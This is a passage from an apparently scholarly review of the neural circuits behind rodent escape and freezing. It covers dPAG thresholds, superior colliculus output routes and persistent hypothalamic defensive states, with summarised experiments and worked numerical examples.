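
Raising the threshold by a quarter delays escape from the strongest threat by 0.14 seconds and from the next strongest by 0.35 seconds, and prevents escape from the threat of strength 2.2. A small change in the threshold therefore matters most for weak threats, where the animal has the most to lose from a false alarm. Duration also matters. An input of 3 that lasts only 0.4 seconds raises the evidence to 0.83, which then decays without triggering an escape.

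With an input of 1, the evidence levels off at 0.5, half the lower threshold, so in this version the animal never flees. Real nervous systems are noisy, and noise can occasionally push the evidence over the threshold. The model in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* includes such noise, along with a reward term that lowers the evidence. When the model is fitted to mice that met looming discs in a corridor, the average evidence crosses the threshold for high-contrast discs but stays below it for low-contrast ones, so escapes from low-contrast discs come from chance fluctuations. This would explain why a mouse flees from the same faint disc on only some trials.

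Branco's group found that a voltage change in a dPAG neuron dies away with a time constant of about 28 milliseconds, which is too fast for a single cell's membrane to add up evidence over half a second. The slower build-up, with its half-second time constant, probably depends largely on the SC neurons that keep one another active.

In the formula, the time to escape depends on the threshold h and the input I only through their ratio, so doubling the threshold has the same effect as halving the input. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a mouse that is slow to flee has a high threshold or sees a weaker threat, and telling the two apart takes recordings from the brain.

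### Neurons that hold escape back

The weak synapse makes escape hard to start, but animals also need a threshold they can adjust. Inhibitory neurons in the dPAG that act directly on the excitatory ones may provide this. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) studied these inhibitory neurons in mice in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*. The neurons are "tonically active", meaning they fire continuously, and they release the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

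In slices, the inhibitory neurons fired about five times a second at very regular intervals. They kept firing when the researchers blocked input from other cells, so the rhythm comes from the neurons themselves. Of 42 excitatory neurons, 39 were silent. Activating the inhibitory cells with light inhibited 85% of the excitatory neurons after about two milliseconds, which indicates a direct connection.

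Stempel and colleagues then imaged the inhibitory neurons in eight mice during escapes from looming discs and ultrasound. The cells with escape-related activity fell into two groups. In 49 of them, activity fell to its lowest point as the mouse set off. In the other 74, it rose from the start of the threat and peaked when the mouse stopped at the shelter. The first pattern would release the excitatory neurons from inhibition as the escape begins, and the second could shut them down once the mouse is safe.

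The researchers tested both ideas by switching the inhibitory neurons on or off with light:

- Activating them as the threat appeared cut the probability of escape from 88% to 13%.
- Silencing them during a faint, weakly threatening disc raised it from 28% to 78%.
- Activating them after the mouse had started to run often made it stop short of the shelter.
- Silencing them during the run made mice overshoot, and the average escape lengthened from 50 to 69 cm.

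None of this changed how fast the mice moved during ordinary exploration. When the activating light pulses ended just as the threat appeared, mice fled about as often as usual, so the inhibition seems to affect escape only while it lasts.

In the illustration's terms, silencing the inhibitory cells resembles lowering the threshold from 1.25 to 1 for a threat of strength 2.2. The evidence that these cells affect the threshold is good, because the manipulation worked in both directions. It is less clear how mice use this control in ordinary life, because light drives the whole population up or down together, while in natural escapes some cells go quiet as others become active. Stempel and colleagues do not know whether these two groups are distinct types of neuron, or whether the cells' background firing changes when a mouse learns to stop fleeing.

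This brake acts on the excitatory dPAG neurons whether the threat signal comes from the SC, the auditory midbrain or the hypothalamus. The vLGN instead suppresses the SC, which in the model would reduce the input without changing the threshold.

### Two species with different thresholds

Evolution can also shift the threshold. Two closely related North American deer mice are *Peromyscus maniculatus*, here called the prairie mouse, which lives in dense vegetation, and *Peromyscus polionotus*, the oldfield mouse, which lives in open fields with little cover. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared how laboratory-born animals of both species responded to the same looming discs.

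| Contrast of the disc | Prairie mice that escaped | Oldfield mice that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Both species mostly froze at low contrast and mostly fled at full contrast, but they behaved quite differently in between. Baier and colleagues estimate that the oldfield mouse needs about twice as intense a threat as the other species to switch from freezing to escape. Even at full contrast it fled later, and 73% of the oldfield mice that fled had frozen first. Freezing first makes sense in an open field, where running is conspicuous and there may be nowhere to hide, although the researchers did not test whether it improves survival.

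Poorer eyesight would produce the same behaviour, so the difference could again lie in the input rather than the threshold. Baier and colleagues rejected this explanation for two reasons. Neurons in the upper SC responded to contrast similarly in the two species. The difference also appeared with a threatening sound, from which 12 of 24 prairie mice escaped but only one of 19 oldfield mice. The cause therefore lies after the point where signals from the eyes and ears come together. The difference also persisted without a shelter in the arena, when 17 of 23 prairie mice fled but only one of 20 oldfield mice.

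The dPAG was the first place where the two species' brains clearly differed. After showing the mice repeated looming discs, the researchers counted cells containing FOS, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The two species had similar numbers of these cells in the deep medial SC, but the prairie mouse had about 1.5 times as many as the oldfield mouse in the dPAG, even when their escape speeds matched. Electrode recordings showed that dPAG activity correlated with running speed in the prairie mouse but hardly at all in the oldfield mouse.

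Baier and colleagues then used light to stimulate mainly excitatory dPAG neurons, which made prairie mice speed up, while oldfield mice tended to slow down or stop. Inhibiting the dPAG with an engineered receptor delayed the prairie mice's escapes enough to match the oldfield mice's timing, but both species could still flee.

The researchers propose that one or more inhibitory inputs to the dPAG became stronger in the oldfield mouse. In support of this, dPAG neurons from the two species are about equally excitable when isolated in slices. But looming discs activated more inhibitory dPAG neurons in the prairie mouse, which flees readily, whereas stronger local inhibition in the oldfield mouse would suggest the reverse. The FOS count cannot settle whether local inhibition differs, because it adds up activity over several minutes, and Stempel and colleagues found that many of these inhibitory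 cells are most active at the end of an escape. The inhibition could also come from outside the dPAG.

A raised threshold may not fully explain the oldfield mouse's behavior. If that were the only difference, strong stimulation of its dPAG neurons should have made it run, but higher light power slowed its bursts of acceleration further. Neurons that promote freezing lie among those that promote escape, so the light may have activated a different mixture of cells.

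The inhibition experiment also fits poorly with the 2018 result, in which laboratory mice with a silenced dPAG froze instead of fleeing. Baier and colleagues infer that deer mice have escape pathways that bypass the dPAG, perhaps through the parabigeminal or cuneiform nuclei. That is plausible, but the methods also differed. The 2018 experiment used muscimol, which silences a region more completely than the engineered receptor used in the deer mice. The receptor reaches only some of the region's cells, so part of the dPAG may have kept working. Testing muscimol in deer mice would help separate these explanations.

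### Cells on a hair trigger

By 2018 the main obstacle to escape seemed to be the weak synapse. Branco's laboratory has since studied the neurons on the receiving side of that synapse. Yaara Lefler and others built a lightweight platform that floats on a cushion of air, so a mouse can move an arena around itself and run to a shelter while its head stays still. This let them keep a fine glass electrode on a single dPAG neuron while the mouse escaped. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes the results, which the group has released as a preprint.

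The neurons were quiet while the mouse explored and fired when it escaped. They were highly excitable and, according to the centre, needed thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other brain areas. The slice recordings from 2018 were an early sign of this. The cells had an electrical resistance of about 0.55 gigaohms, so a steady current of only 10 picoamperes would shift their voltage by 5.5 millivolts.

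Some dPAG cells fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed put, which was puzzling if dPAG activity is the command to run. The group then used probes to record from hundreds of neurons at once and found that the decision depended on how many cells fired, not on whether a given cell fired or how strongly.

Counting how many neurons fire can produce a reliable decision even when each neuron is unreliable. Suppose, for example, that a mouse flees when at least 30 of 100 neurons fire, and that each fires independently of the others. If a weak threat gives each neuron a 20% chance of firing, the mouse flees about 1% of the time. If a stronger threat doubles that chance to 40%, the mouse flees more than 98% of the time.

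These findings change the 2018 account in two ways. First, "threshold" now means both the very small input that makes one dPAG cell fire and the number of firing cells that makes the mouse run, which is still unknown. The weak synapse still matters because it keeps most SC activity from reaching dPAG cells, which would respond to very little input. Second, dPAG activity looked in 2018 like a pure signal of the choice to escape. Each cell's firing now looks more like one contribution to that choice, since some cells that promote running fire even when the mouse does not run.

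The high excitability of dPAG cells also helps once the escape has begun, because it lets them convert irregular bursts of input into a steady response that can keep the mouse running. That response is the same for a sound as for a shadow, so information about the kind of threat is present in the SC but lost in the dPAG.

Researchers do not yet know how the required number of cells is set. Lefler's group suspects that it can change quickly with the surroundings or with hunger. In an earlier conference abstract, *Periaqueductal Gray Neurons are All-or-none Threat Gates Modulated by Escape Experience*, Lefler, Fudge and colleagues (2025) describe a possible mechanism for change in single cells. They report that repeated threats left some dPAG neurons partly activated for several minutes. The cells stayed silent but needed less input to fire, and later threats were more likely to cause escape.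 The likely cause is a temporary loss of local inhibition, which would fit what Stempel and colleagues found. However, mice that meet many harmless discs usually become less responsive, so an opposing process must compete with this sensitisation.

### The timing of the inputs

The dPAG receives direct input from the midbrain, hypothalamus and cortex, so it can combine signs of danger with information about the surroundings and the animal's state. Neuroscientists would normally expect the more influential regions to have stronger synapses, or synapses closer to the cell body, whose signals fade less before they reach it.

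Yu Lin Tan and others in Branco's laboratory looked for such differences in mice and found none. Their preprint, *Presynaptic temporal dynamics flexibly set input weights in the mouse escape circuit* (2026), attributes each region's influence mainly to the timing of its impulses. An input had more effect on dPAG neurons when its cells fired in rapid bursts or when many of them fired together.

The group first recorded from several brain regions at once in freely moving mice. According to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *It's not the wiring that matters. It's the rhythm* (2026), the mice escaped, hunted crickets, searched for food, met females and smelled predators. A statistical model then estimated how strongly firing in one region changed the chance of firing in the dPAG. These estimates can mislead because two regions may fire together when a third drives both. The researchers therefore also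 stimulated individual points on the branches of dPAG neurons and measured the signal that reached the cell body. The cells are so electrically compact that an input had nearly the same effect wherever it landed.

Timing should matter a lot in a cell like this because its time constant is 28 milliseconds. If a second impulse arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, it adds to about 70% of the first one's effect on the voltage. After 100 milliseconds, only about 3% remains. A burst can therefore push a neuron over its threshold when the same number of impulses spread over a second would not. Synchrony also breaks the assumption of independence in the example with 100 neurons. If the inputs to many dPAG cells arrive together, the cells will tend to fire together, and the count can jump from low to high at once.

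The preprint also explains the SC's influence differently. The 2018 account emphasised a special synapse that filters out weak signals and strengthens with use. In the newer account, the connections from the SC are not special, and a strong threat gets through because it makes SC neurons fire in dense, coordinated bursts. The two explanations overlap, since a synapse that strengthens during rapid firing favours bursts. But the newer one also predicts that a region can gain or lose influence within moments without its connections changing. Tan and colleagues confirmed this for the cortex, whose effect on dPAG neurons changed rapidly when mice faced conflicting motives.

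## What makes an animal freeze instead of fleeing?

When Branco's group silenced the dPAG, mice froze in response to a looming disc instead of fleeing as they normally would. Freezing must therefore have its own pathway, and a mouse that has detected a threat must still choose between freezing and fleeing.

### When each response helps

A motionless animal is hard to see. *The neural circuits of innate fear* suggests that freezing keeps rodents hidden from birds of prey, which find them by sight. Running reveals an animal's position but may take it out of the predator's reach.

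Suppose a hawk notices a motionless mouse with probability d and then catches it with probability c. It always notices a running mouse, which it catches with probability r. Freezing is the safer choice when

d × c < r

With invented numbers, let c be 0.9 and let r be 0.3 when a burrow is nearby. If the hawk is cruising far overhead and d is 0.1, freezing gives the mouse a 9% risk of death, compared with 30% for running. Once the hawk dives at the mouse, d is close to 1, so freezing carries about a 90% risk and the mouse should run. If there is no burrow and r rises to 0.95, freezing is slightly better even during the dive.

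In *Vision Guides Selection of Freeze or Flight Defense Strategies in Mice* (2016), Gioia De Franceschi and others tested whether mice can choose between freezing and fleeing by sight alone. Mice mostly froze when a small dark disc swept across an overhead screen, imitating a cruising bird, and mostly fled when a disc loomed, imitating an attacking one.

The same laboratory repeated the comparison in *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*. The sweeping disc was about 5 degrees wide and took 3.5 seconds to cross the screen. Mice froze in 45 of 80 trials and fled in 15, almost the reverse of their response to looming discs. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* reports the same pattern in mice, from 30 trials with each stimulus.

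Immobility is not always defensive. The laboratory counted a mouse as freezing if it moved at less than 2 cm per second for at least half a second. By that measure, mice also froze in 40 of 81 trials when the small disc swept across a screen at the side of the arena. But they approached that screen in 80% of trials, versus 50% of comparable periods without a stimulus. Some of the mice that froze may have paused to watch possible prey.

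An animal's own state also affects whether it freezes or flees. *Speed dependent descending control of freezing behavior in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that a fruit fly's response to a looming stimulus depends on how fast it is walking when the stimulus appears. Silencing one pair of neurons that descend from the brain disrupted freezing but did not prevent fleeing, so the two responses have partly separate controls.

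### Two routes out of the superior colliculus

Besides the dPAG, the SC projects to the parabigeminal nucleus (a small midbrain structure) and the lateral posterior thalamus (the rodent counterpart of the primate pulvinar). Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, compared these two routes in mice.

In the first experiment, 58 male mice saw a looming disc in an open field. Of these, 44 ran for about half a second and then froze for an average of 28 seconds. The other 14 froze immediately. Each mouse kept to the same pattern over three trials.

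The researchers then traced both routes to neurons in the upper SC that contain the protein parvalbumin. Very few of these neurons projected to both targets. The researchers stimulated each route with light. They also silenced each target with tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from releasing transmitter, and used a bacterial sodium channel to make the cells in each target more excitable.

| Manipulation | Parabigeminal nucleus | Lateral posterior thalamus |
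|---|---|---|
| Light on the fibres arriving from the SC (15 mice each) | Running for 1.1 s, then freezing for 47 s | Immediate freezing for 8.6 s |
| Light on the target's own excitatory neurons | Running for 0.9 s, then freezing for 29 s | Immediate freezing for 14 s |
| Silencing, followed by a looming disc | All mice froze without running | All mice ran and then froze |
| Higher excitability, followed by a looming disc | Mice that ran first rose from 66.7% to 100% | Mice that only froze rose from 26.7% to 60% |

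The first route can lead to freezing as well as escape. Stimulating this parabigeminal route produced the longest freezing, once the mouse had stopped running. Mice with a silenced lateral posterior thalamus also still froze after running. The thalamic route therefore seems necessary for immediate freezing, while some other route can produce the freezing that follows flight.

Shang and colleagues propose that the two targets compete. In recordings from six mice per target, both became active when the disc appeared, and the size of their response did not depend on what the mouse did. The SC apparently sends the alarm along both routes, and whichever route has more influence downstream determines the behavior. The excitability experiment supports this, although its thalamic result is weak. The 26.7% figure matches 4 of 15 mice, and if both groups had 15 mice, a rise from 4 to 9 would give a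 P value of about 0.14 in an exact test.

Another result fits the proposal less well. Silencing the parvalbumin neurons in the SC made mice run more slowly and freeze less completely, but it hardly changed how many ran before freezing (17 of 27, compared with 19 of 27 controls). In the upper SC, only 56% of the neurons projecting to the parabigeminal nucleus and 66% of those projecting to the thalamus contained parvalbumin, so other SC cells probably send signals to both targets as well.

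### From the thalamus to the amygdala

Wei, Liu and colleagues had already followed the thalamic route further in *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015). They worked mainly with excitatory neurons in the medial SC, at the upper edge of its intermediate layers. Only about 5% of these cells contained parvalbumin, so the two research groups followed largely different neurons to the same thalamic nucleus.

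Silencing the cells with light while a disc loomed overhead sharply reduced freezing in eight mice. Activating them for 2.5 seconds made 15 mice freeze for an average of 57 seconds, and heart rate fell by about 10% in the eight mice measured. The heart is known to slow when animals freeze in response to danger, so the light probably did not merely stop the mice from moving. Stimulating the lateral SC did not have this effect.

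When Wei and colleagues shone light only on the fibre endings in the lateral posterior thalamus, mice froze for an average of 100 seconds. Light on an ending can also send impulses back to the cell body, which could then activate other targets. The researchers therefore blocked glutamate receptors in the thalamus, and the light no longer made the mice freeze, so the signal had to cross a synapse there.

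The researchers then used viral tracing to show that the same part of the thalamus connects to the lateral amygdala. In anaesthetised mice, 13 of 38 amygdala neurons responded to SC stimulation, after 13 milliseconds on average. When the researchers silenced the amygdala's main input region with muscimol, none of seven mice froze in response to SC stimulation. The next day, after the drug had worn off, stimulation made them freeze again.

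This does not conflict with the finding that mice with a silenced amygdala can flee from a looming disc, because the two experiments tested different responses. The short delay in the amygdala is also a poor guide to how quickly a mouse freezes. Wei and colleagues' mice froze about 0.9 seconds after the light came on, whereas Shang and colleagues' mice froze 0.13 seconds after light activated the thalamic route. In three freely moving mice, the SC neurons fired only during the light, but amygdala neurons kept firing afterwards, roughly for as long as the mouse stayed still. The amygdala may therefore matter more for maintaining the freeze than for starting it.

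The thalamic route has at least one other function. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that a connection from the SC to the lateral posterior thalamus suppresses fear of heights in male mice. That connection ends in the medial rostral part of the nucleus, while Wei and colleagues stimulated the lateral rostral part. Neighbouring parts may have opposite effects on fear, so silencing the whole nucleus could mix those effects.

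### A third route through the ventral tegmental area

The ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region best known for its reward-related dopamine neurons, also contains inhibitory neurons. *The Superior Colliculus* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists these inhibitory neurons among the targets of excitatory SC cells. *A VTA GABAergic Neural Circuit Mediates Visually Evoked Innate Defensive Responses* (Zhou and colleagues, 2019) found that they respond to a looming stimulus in mice. Inhibiting them reduced flight, and activating them with light produced flight without a threat.

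Some of these neurons project to the central amygdala, which Zhou and colleagues also found to be involved in the behaviour. The parabigeminal nucleus projects there too. This is puzzling because the central amygdala is also part of the main circuit for freezing. The inhibitory neurons may suppress the central amygdala cells that promote freezing, which would make flight more likely. The routes may also end on different types of cell, since the central amygdala contains many.

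### Does escape need the parabigeminal nucleus?

In Shang and colleagues' experiment, silencing the parabigeminal nucleus stopped mice from fleeing a looming disc, but silencing it did not stop them when Branco's group made them run by stimulating the medial superior colliculus.

The two groups probably got different results mainly because they activated the escape circuit at different points. A looming disc first excites the upper SC, where Shang and colleagues found the cells that project to the parabigeminal nucleus. Branco's group stimulated excitatory neurons in the deep SC, which connect directly to the dPAG. If the parabigeminal nucleus helps pass a visual alarm from the upper SC to the escape neurons, stimulating the deep SC would make that help unnecessary. Strong artificial stimulation could also push the dPAG past its threshold without help that a natural stimulus would need.

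The nucleus could provide that help through its connections back to the SC. Deichler, Carrasco and colleagues (2020), in *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms*, traced these connections in the degu, a day-active South American rodent. The rear part of the nucleus exchanges fibres with the SC on the same side. The front part projects to the opposite SC, but only to its medial part, which represents the space overhead. Degus also flee mainly from threats above them. In tests, 10 of 16 escaped from a looming disc overhead, but only 4 of 19 escaped from one lower down.

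On this account, stimulating the parabigeminal nucleus with light makes a mouse run partly by exciting the SC. The evidence is anatomical and comes from another species, but the idea could be tested by silencing the medial SC, which should weaken the running that parabigeminal stimulation produces. The nucleus also has a more direct path, since *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* notes that it projects to the dorsolateral periaqueductal gray.

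Stray injections are another possible cause. In four degus, Deichler and colleagues missed the parabigeminal nucleus and injected just beside it, and the tracer appeared in the deeper SC and the dorsolateral periaqueductal gray, two regions involved in escape. If toxin or a light-sensitive channel spread into this tissue in mice, its effects would look like those of the nucleus. Shang and colleagues used small injections and checked where the virus had gone, which makes such spread less likely.

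The two groups also measured different things. Branco's mice ran to a shelter, while Shang and colleagues counted a mouse as escaping if its peak speed during the disc exceeded its average speed beforehand and it then slowed down. A mouse that had averaged 10 cm per second and briefly reached 12 would qualify, so some of these "escapes" may have been small bursts of movement. This loose criterion makes the silencing result more striking, because no mouse with a silenced nucleus met it.

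Branco's group tested only three mice with the parabigeminal nucleus silenced, too few to rule out a moderate contribution. The missing experiment is to silence the nucleus briefly with muscimol, show the mice a looming disc and give them a shelter to run to.

### How the lower periaqueductal gray produces freezing

In *Midbrain circuits for defensive behaviour*, Tovote, Esposito and colleagues (2016) worked out how the amygdala makes a mouse freeze. They used light to activate excitatory neurons in the ventrolateral (lower side) part of the periaqueductal gray, and the mice froze. Inhibiting the same neurons reduced freezing.

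Local inhibitory neurons normally restrain these excitatory cells. When the central amygdala becomes active, its fibres inhibit the local neurons, which lets the excitatory cells fire. They excite the magnocellular nucleus in the medulla, at the base of the brain, which connects to the motor circuits of the spinal cord. The brain therefore actively produces freezing, even though the mouse does not move. These connections also complete a possible path for the freezing that Wei and colleagues studied, from the SC through the lateral posterior thalamus and amygdala to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray.

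Tovote and colleagues found that the circuits for freezing and flight interact. Excitatory cells in the upper, escape-promoting part of the periaqueductal gray (the dPAG) appear to activate local inhibitory neurons in the lower part, which would suppress freezing while the mouse runs. If so, silencing the dPAG would remove both the signal to run and a brake on freezing, as the behaviour of Branco's mice suggests. The two parts are not completely separate in function, though, since stimulating excitatory cells in the dPAG produced flight interspersed with freezing.

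### What a shelter changes

Mice usually freeze if they have nowhere to hide. Wei and colleagues removed the nest from their arena and showed eight mice a looming disc overhead. Five froze immediately, and three ran to a corner and froze there. In the inequality above, taking the nest away raises r, the chance that the predator catches a running mouse.

When Wei and colleagues stimulated the SC with light, six mice that had a nest available still froze before fleeing into it, where they stayed for an average of 14 minutes. The artificial stimulation may have overridden information that would normally have made them run at once.

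Vale and colleagues found that changes to the surroundings could quickly switch a mouse's response from escape to freezing. Rodents differ in how much they depend on a shelter. The prairie mice that Baier and colleagues studied mostly fled even without one, perhaps because cover is rarely far away in their habitat.

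## What does the hypothalamus add to defence?

The routes out of the SC suit dangers that are over within seconds, such as a hawk's dive. With the smell of a cat, or a rat moving about near the nest, the danger usually continues after the signal has stopped. If a predator that has just gone quiet stays in the area for another ten minutes on average, and is equally likely to leave at any moment, there is still a 90% chance that it is nearby a minute later. A mouse that goes back to feeding as soon as the noise stops therefore takes a large risk.

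A smell also gives little information about where the predator is, so running could take the animal towards it. According to *Human threat circuits*, rats and mice typically investigate such partial signs rather than flee or freeze. *Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat* reports that fresh and old cat saliva activated different groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus. Activity rose with the intensity of freezing only in the group that responded to fresh saliva.

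### From the nose to the periaqueductal gray

In rodents, predator odours reach the hypothalamus through the medial amygdala, as *Olfactory instruction for fear* describes. There they activate the medial hypothalamic defence system, which consists mainly of three connected nuclei:

- the anterior hypothalamic nucleus;
- the dorsomedial part of the ventromedial nucleus (VMHdm);
- the dorsal premammillary nucleus (PMd), near the back of the hypothalamus.

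The VMHdm projects to the anterior nucleus and the PMd, and directly to the dPAG, whose excitatory neurons trigger escape. The anterior nucleus also projects to the PMd and the periaqueductal gray. The PMd provides the strongest known input to the dorsolateral part of the periaqueductal gray. Signals from a predator's smell can therefore reach the dPAG by several paths of different lengths.

The anterior nucleus is the least understood of the three. Coletta and Laing (2026) note in *The anterior hypothalamic area* that about 90% of the nucleus's neurons are inhibitory. In mice, stimulating its excitatory neurons caused running and jumping, while stimulating the inhibitory ones increased sniffing. The ventral hippocampus also sends the nucleus input about the place where a predator is present, and the effect of this input depends on whether the animal can escape.

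### Predators and rivals

Mice also defend themselves against other mice, using partly different neurons. In 2013, Silva and others used an engineered receptor to silence VMHdm neurons in mice. As Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015) recount in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, this weakened the mice's defence against a rat but not their responses to an aggressive mouse or an electric shock.

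Defence against an aggressive mouse requires the neighbouring ventrolateral part of the same nucleus, according to *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus*. That part is also necessary for mounting and territorial aggression. *The neural circuits of innate fear* describes a separation before the hypothalamus, with different parts of the medial amygdala passing on signals from predators and from members of the same species. Separate circuits make sense because a mouse may need to fight, mate with or avoid another mouse but has little reason to approach a predator.

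### Stimulating the ventromedial neurons

Kunwar and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel in VMHdm neurons that carry the genetic marker SF1. These neurons make up about 60% of the cells there. Ten seconds of light made mice freeze after about 0.45 seconds. In roughly half of the animals, the freezing gave way after about eight seconds to a burst of undirected running at more than 30 cm per second, often with vigorous jumping. The burst ended about 0.3 seconds after the light went off.

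The response depended on how strongly the light activated the neurons:

| Light intensity (mW/mm²) | Effect in mice |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Left the side of a box where the light came on |
| 0.65 | Froze |
| 1.0 | Stopped mating, fighting or feeding |
| 5.25 | Froze, then ran and jumped |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they come from separate experiments, some with light in one half of the brain and some with light in both. But in a direct comparison, triggering a burst took about five times as much light as triggering freezing. In two mice with an optic fibre on each side, light on one side caused only freezing, while light on both sides could also cause a burst. More SF1 neurons showed the activity marker FOS after a burst than after freezing alone.

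The results suggest that one population can produce different defences at different levels of activity. They do not show that every neuron contributes to every behaviour, because brighter light may recruit a separate group with a higher threshold. The delay before the burst may occur because downstream circuits add up the input until it crosses a second threshold, or because the cells that produce freezing tire and stop suppressing those that produce running.

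### Removing them

In another group of mice, Kunwar and colleagues killed more than 90% of the SF1 neurons. These mice spent much more time near a caged rat than controls did, and some climbed onto the cage and tried to push their noses through the mesh. They also seemed less anxious in three standard tests, including one that measures how long a mouse stays in the lit half of a box.

When a tone preceded a shock, the mice took longer than controls to learn to freeze at the tone, but they eventually froze as much. This conflicts with the 2013 finding that silencing the neurons affected only defence against predators. Killing cells removes their function more completely than silencing them with an engineered receptor, which could explain the difference. Killing cells can also damage their neighbours, although the researchers counted one neighbouring cell type and found no loss.

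Mice without the SF1 neurons still fled from or froze at a looming disc about as often as controls. The reaction therefore does not depend on these neurons, although with only nine or ten mice per group, the test could have missed a modest effect. In later recordings, a looming disc activated the neurons only weakly.

### Separate output branches

Wang, Chen and Lin (2015) tested what the VMHdm's branches do by activating the fibre endings in each target with light. Light in the dPAG made mice immobile, while light in the anterior nucleus caused avoidance, running and jumping, and briefly suppressed drinking.

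The first result is surprising because the dPAG is better known for escape than for freezing. The VMHdm fibres may end on different dPAG cells from the ones that the SC excites. Single VMHdm neurons also send branches to both targets, so a natural signal should normally reach both, but the targets may differ in how readily they respond, or other inputs may determine which has more influence. Any impulses that travelled backwards into the other branch would tend to make the effects of the two manipulations more alike, so the difference between them is probably real.

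### Activity that outlasts the threat

Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state*, held an anaesthetised rat close to a mouse for ten seconds. Activity in the mouse's SF1 neurons rose at once and remained raised for more than a minute after the rat had gone. It declined roughly exponentially:

A(t) = A(0) × e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ was 26.7 seconds, so activity fell by half in about 19 seconds, and about 11% remained after a minute. A voltage change in a dPAG neuron fades nearly a thousand times faster. A toy rat caused a weaker and shorter response.

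The group then tested whether this activity sustained the mice's defensive behaviour. After 15 seconds with an awake, caged rat above their open arena, mice stayed close to the walls for minutes. When the researchers silenced the SF1 neurons from five seconds before the rat appeared, the mice did not move towards the walls. When they began silencing the neurons only after removing the rat, the mice moved to the walls but returned to normal sooner than controls. Ongoing SF1 activity therefore helps maintain the defence after the threat has gone.

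Lingering smell is an unlikely explanation, because mice that entered the arena after the rat had left did not hug the walls. The neurons also stayed active after an ultrasonic sound similar to a rat's distress call, and sound leaves no odour.

Part of the persistence comes from the SF1 neurons exciting one another. When Kennedy and colleagues blocked the cells' output with tetanus toxin, the initial response was just as strong but faded faster. In computer models, recurrent excitation alone did not reproduce the recordings. The models that fit best also included fast inhibition and slow excitatory signals that act over seconds, perhaps through neuropeptides.

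Recordings from single cells showed that the persistent activity varied between neurons. Some neurons responded as soon as the rat appeared, and others peaked only after it had gone. Of the neurons that responded to at least one of five stimuli, about 44% responded to only one. For tens of seconds, the pattern of activity still carried information about which stimulus the mouse had met, whereas a stress hormone circulating in the blood would not preserve that information.

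More recent work treats such persistence as accumulation. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that approximate line attractors encode how intense a state is and how long it lasts. A line attractor is a pattern of network activity that can settle at any level along a continuous scale. A brief input moves the activity to a new level, where it stays until another input arrives. In an approximate line attractor, the activity slowly drifts back, as in a leaky integrator with a large τ.

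With τ = 26.7 seconds, 47% of a rustle's effect would remain when a second one came 20 seconds later, so two weak signs could add up to a strong response. With the half-second time constant used earlier to illustrate escape from a looming disc, almost none would remain. The evidence for line attractors comes from models fitted to recordings from mice. Kennedy and colleagues found that the mixture of active cells changes, which suggests that a single scale doesn't fully describe the activity.

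Cheung (2026), in *Neural Coding of Fear*, found that separate clusters of VMHdm neurons in mice encoded threat, safety, novelty or arousal, predatory imminence, and anxiety during encounters with a predator. Stimulating the VMHdm also spread activity across much of the brain. Other regions can show lasting activity of their own. *Persistently increased post-stress activity of paraventricular thalamic neurons* reports that, after animals had smelled a predator, later changes in their behaviour depended on persistently raised activity in the paraventricular thalamus.

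### An emotional state or a motor programme?

Kunwar and colleagues argue that the SF1 neurons produce an emotional state. They mean one that grows with the strength of its cause, persists after the cause is gone, makes the animal avoid the situation and affects many kinds of behaviour. This definition does not require conscious fear, so LeDoux's objection to attributing fear to animals applies more to the word "emotional" than to the experiments.

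When the light went off, mice that had been running froze for two to eight seconds, and many that had been freezing began to run around the edge of the cage. Their speed took about 47 seconds to return to near its earlier level. The switch in behaviour is evidence against a more testable objection, that the light merely starts a motor programme that takes time to run down. If that were so, the mice should have carried on with the same movement for a while.

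This change of behaviour could still be a rebound between opposing motor circuits, like the running that began when SC stimulation ended. But a rebound does not easily explain several other effects of stimulating the SF1 neurons. Mice avoided the centre of a chamber where they had never received light, took longer to resume mating, and had nearly twice the normal level of the stress hormone corticosterone.

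Stimulation also caused learning. After a 20-minute session in which strong light came on whenever they were in their preferred chamber, mice avoided that chamber, and about 38% of the change remained the next day. The PMd also affects more than movement. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* (2023) found that danger-responsive cells there suppress hunger neurons.

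A lasting internal state explains these results better than a motor programme does. The silencing experiment with a real rat is weaker evidence for such a state, because the mice would also have left the walls sooner if the SF1 neurons had simply been driving them there. It is also unclear how much of the state is in the VMHdm and how much is in the regions it activates.

### The same pathway for a rat and a remembered shock

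If these nuclei handled only innate threats, silencing them should not affect learned defence. *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor* (Wang, Schuette and colleagues, 2021) tested this by exposing mice to two threats. One was a live rat tethered at one end of a box 70 cm long. The other was a metal grid that had given the mouse a single two-second shock the day before but was now harmless. Mice approached both threats slowly and fled quickly.

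The researchers recorded from PMd neurons that contain the signalling molecule cholecystokinin, as most cells there do. Activity rose near both threats and during escape, and it fell during freezing. It could predict an escape several seconds in advance, but not an ordinary move away from a toy rat. Activity also tracked escape speed in more cells when the threat was real:

| Situation | Cells whose activity correlated with speed |
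|---|---|
| Toy rat | 56 of 461 (12%) |
| Live rat | 100 of 466 (21%) |
| Grid before any shock | 50 of 621 (8%) |
| Grid the day after the shock | 122 of 513 (24%) |

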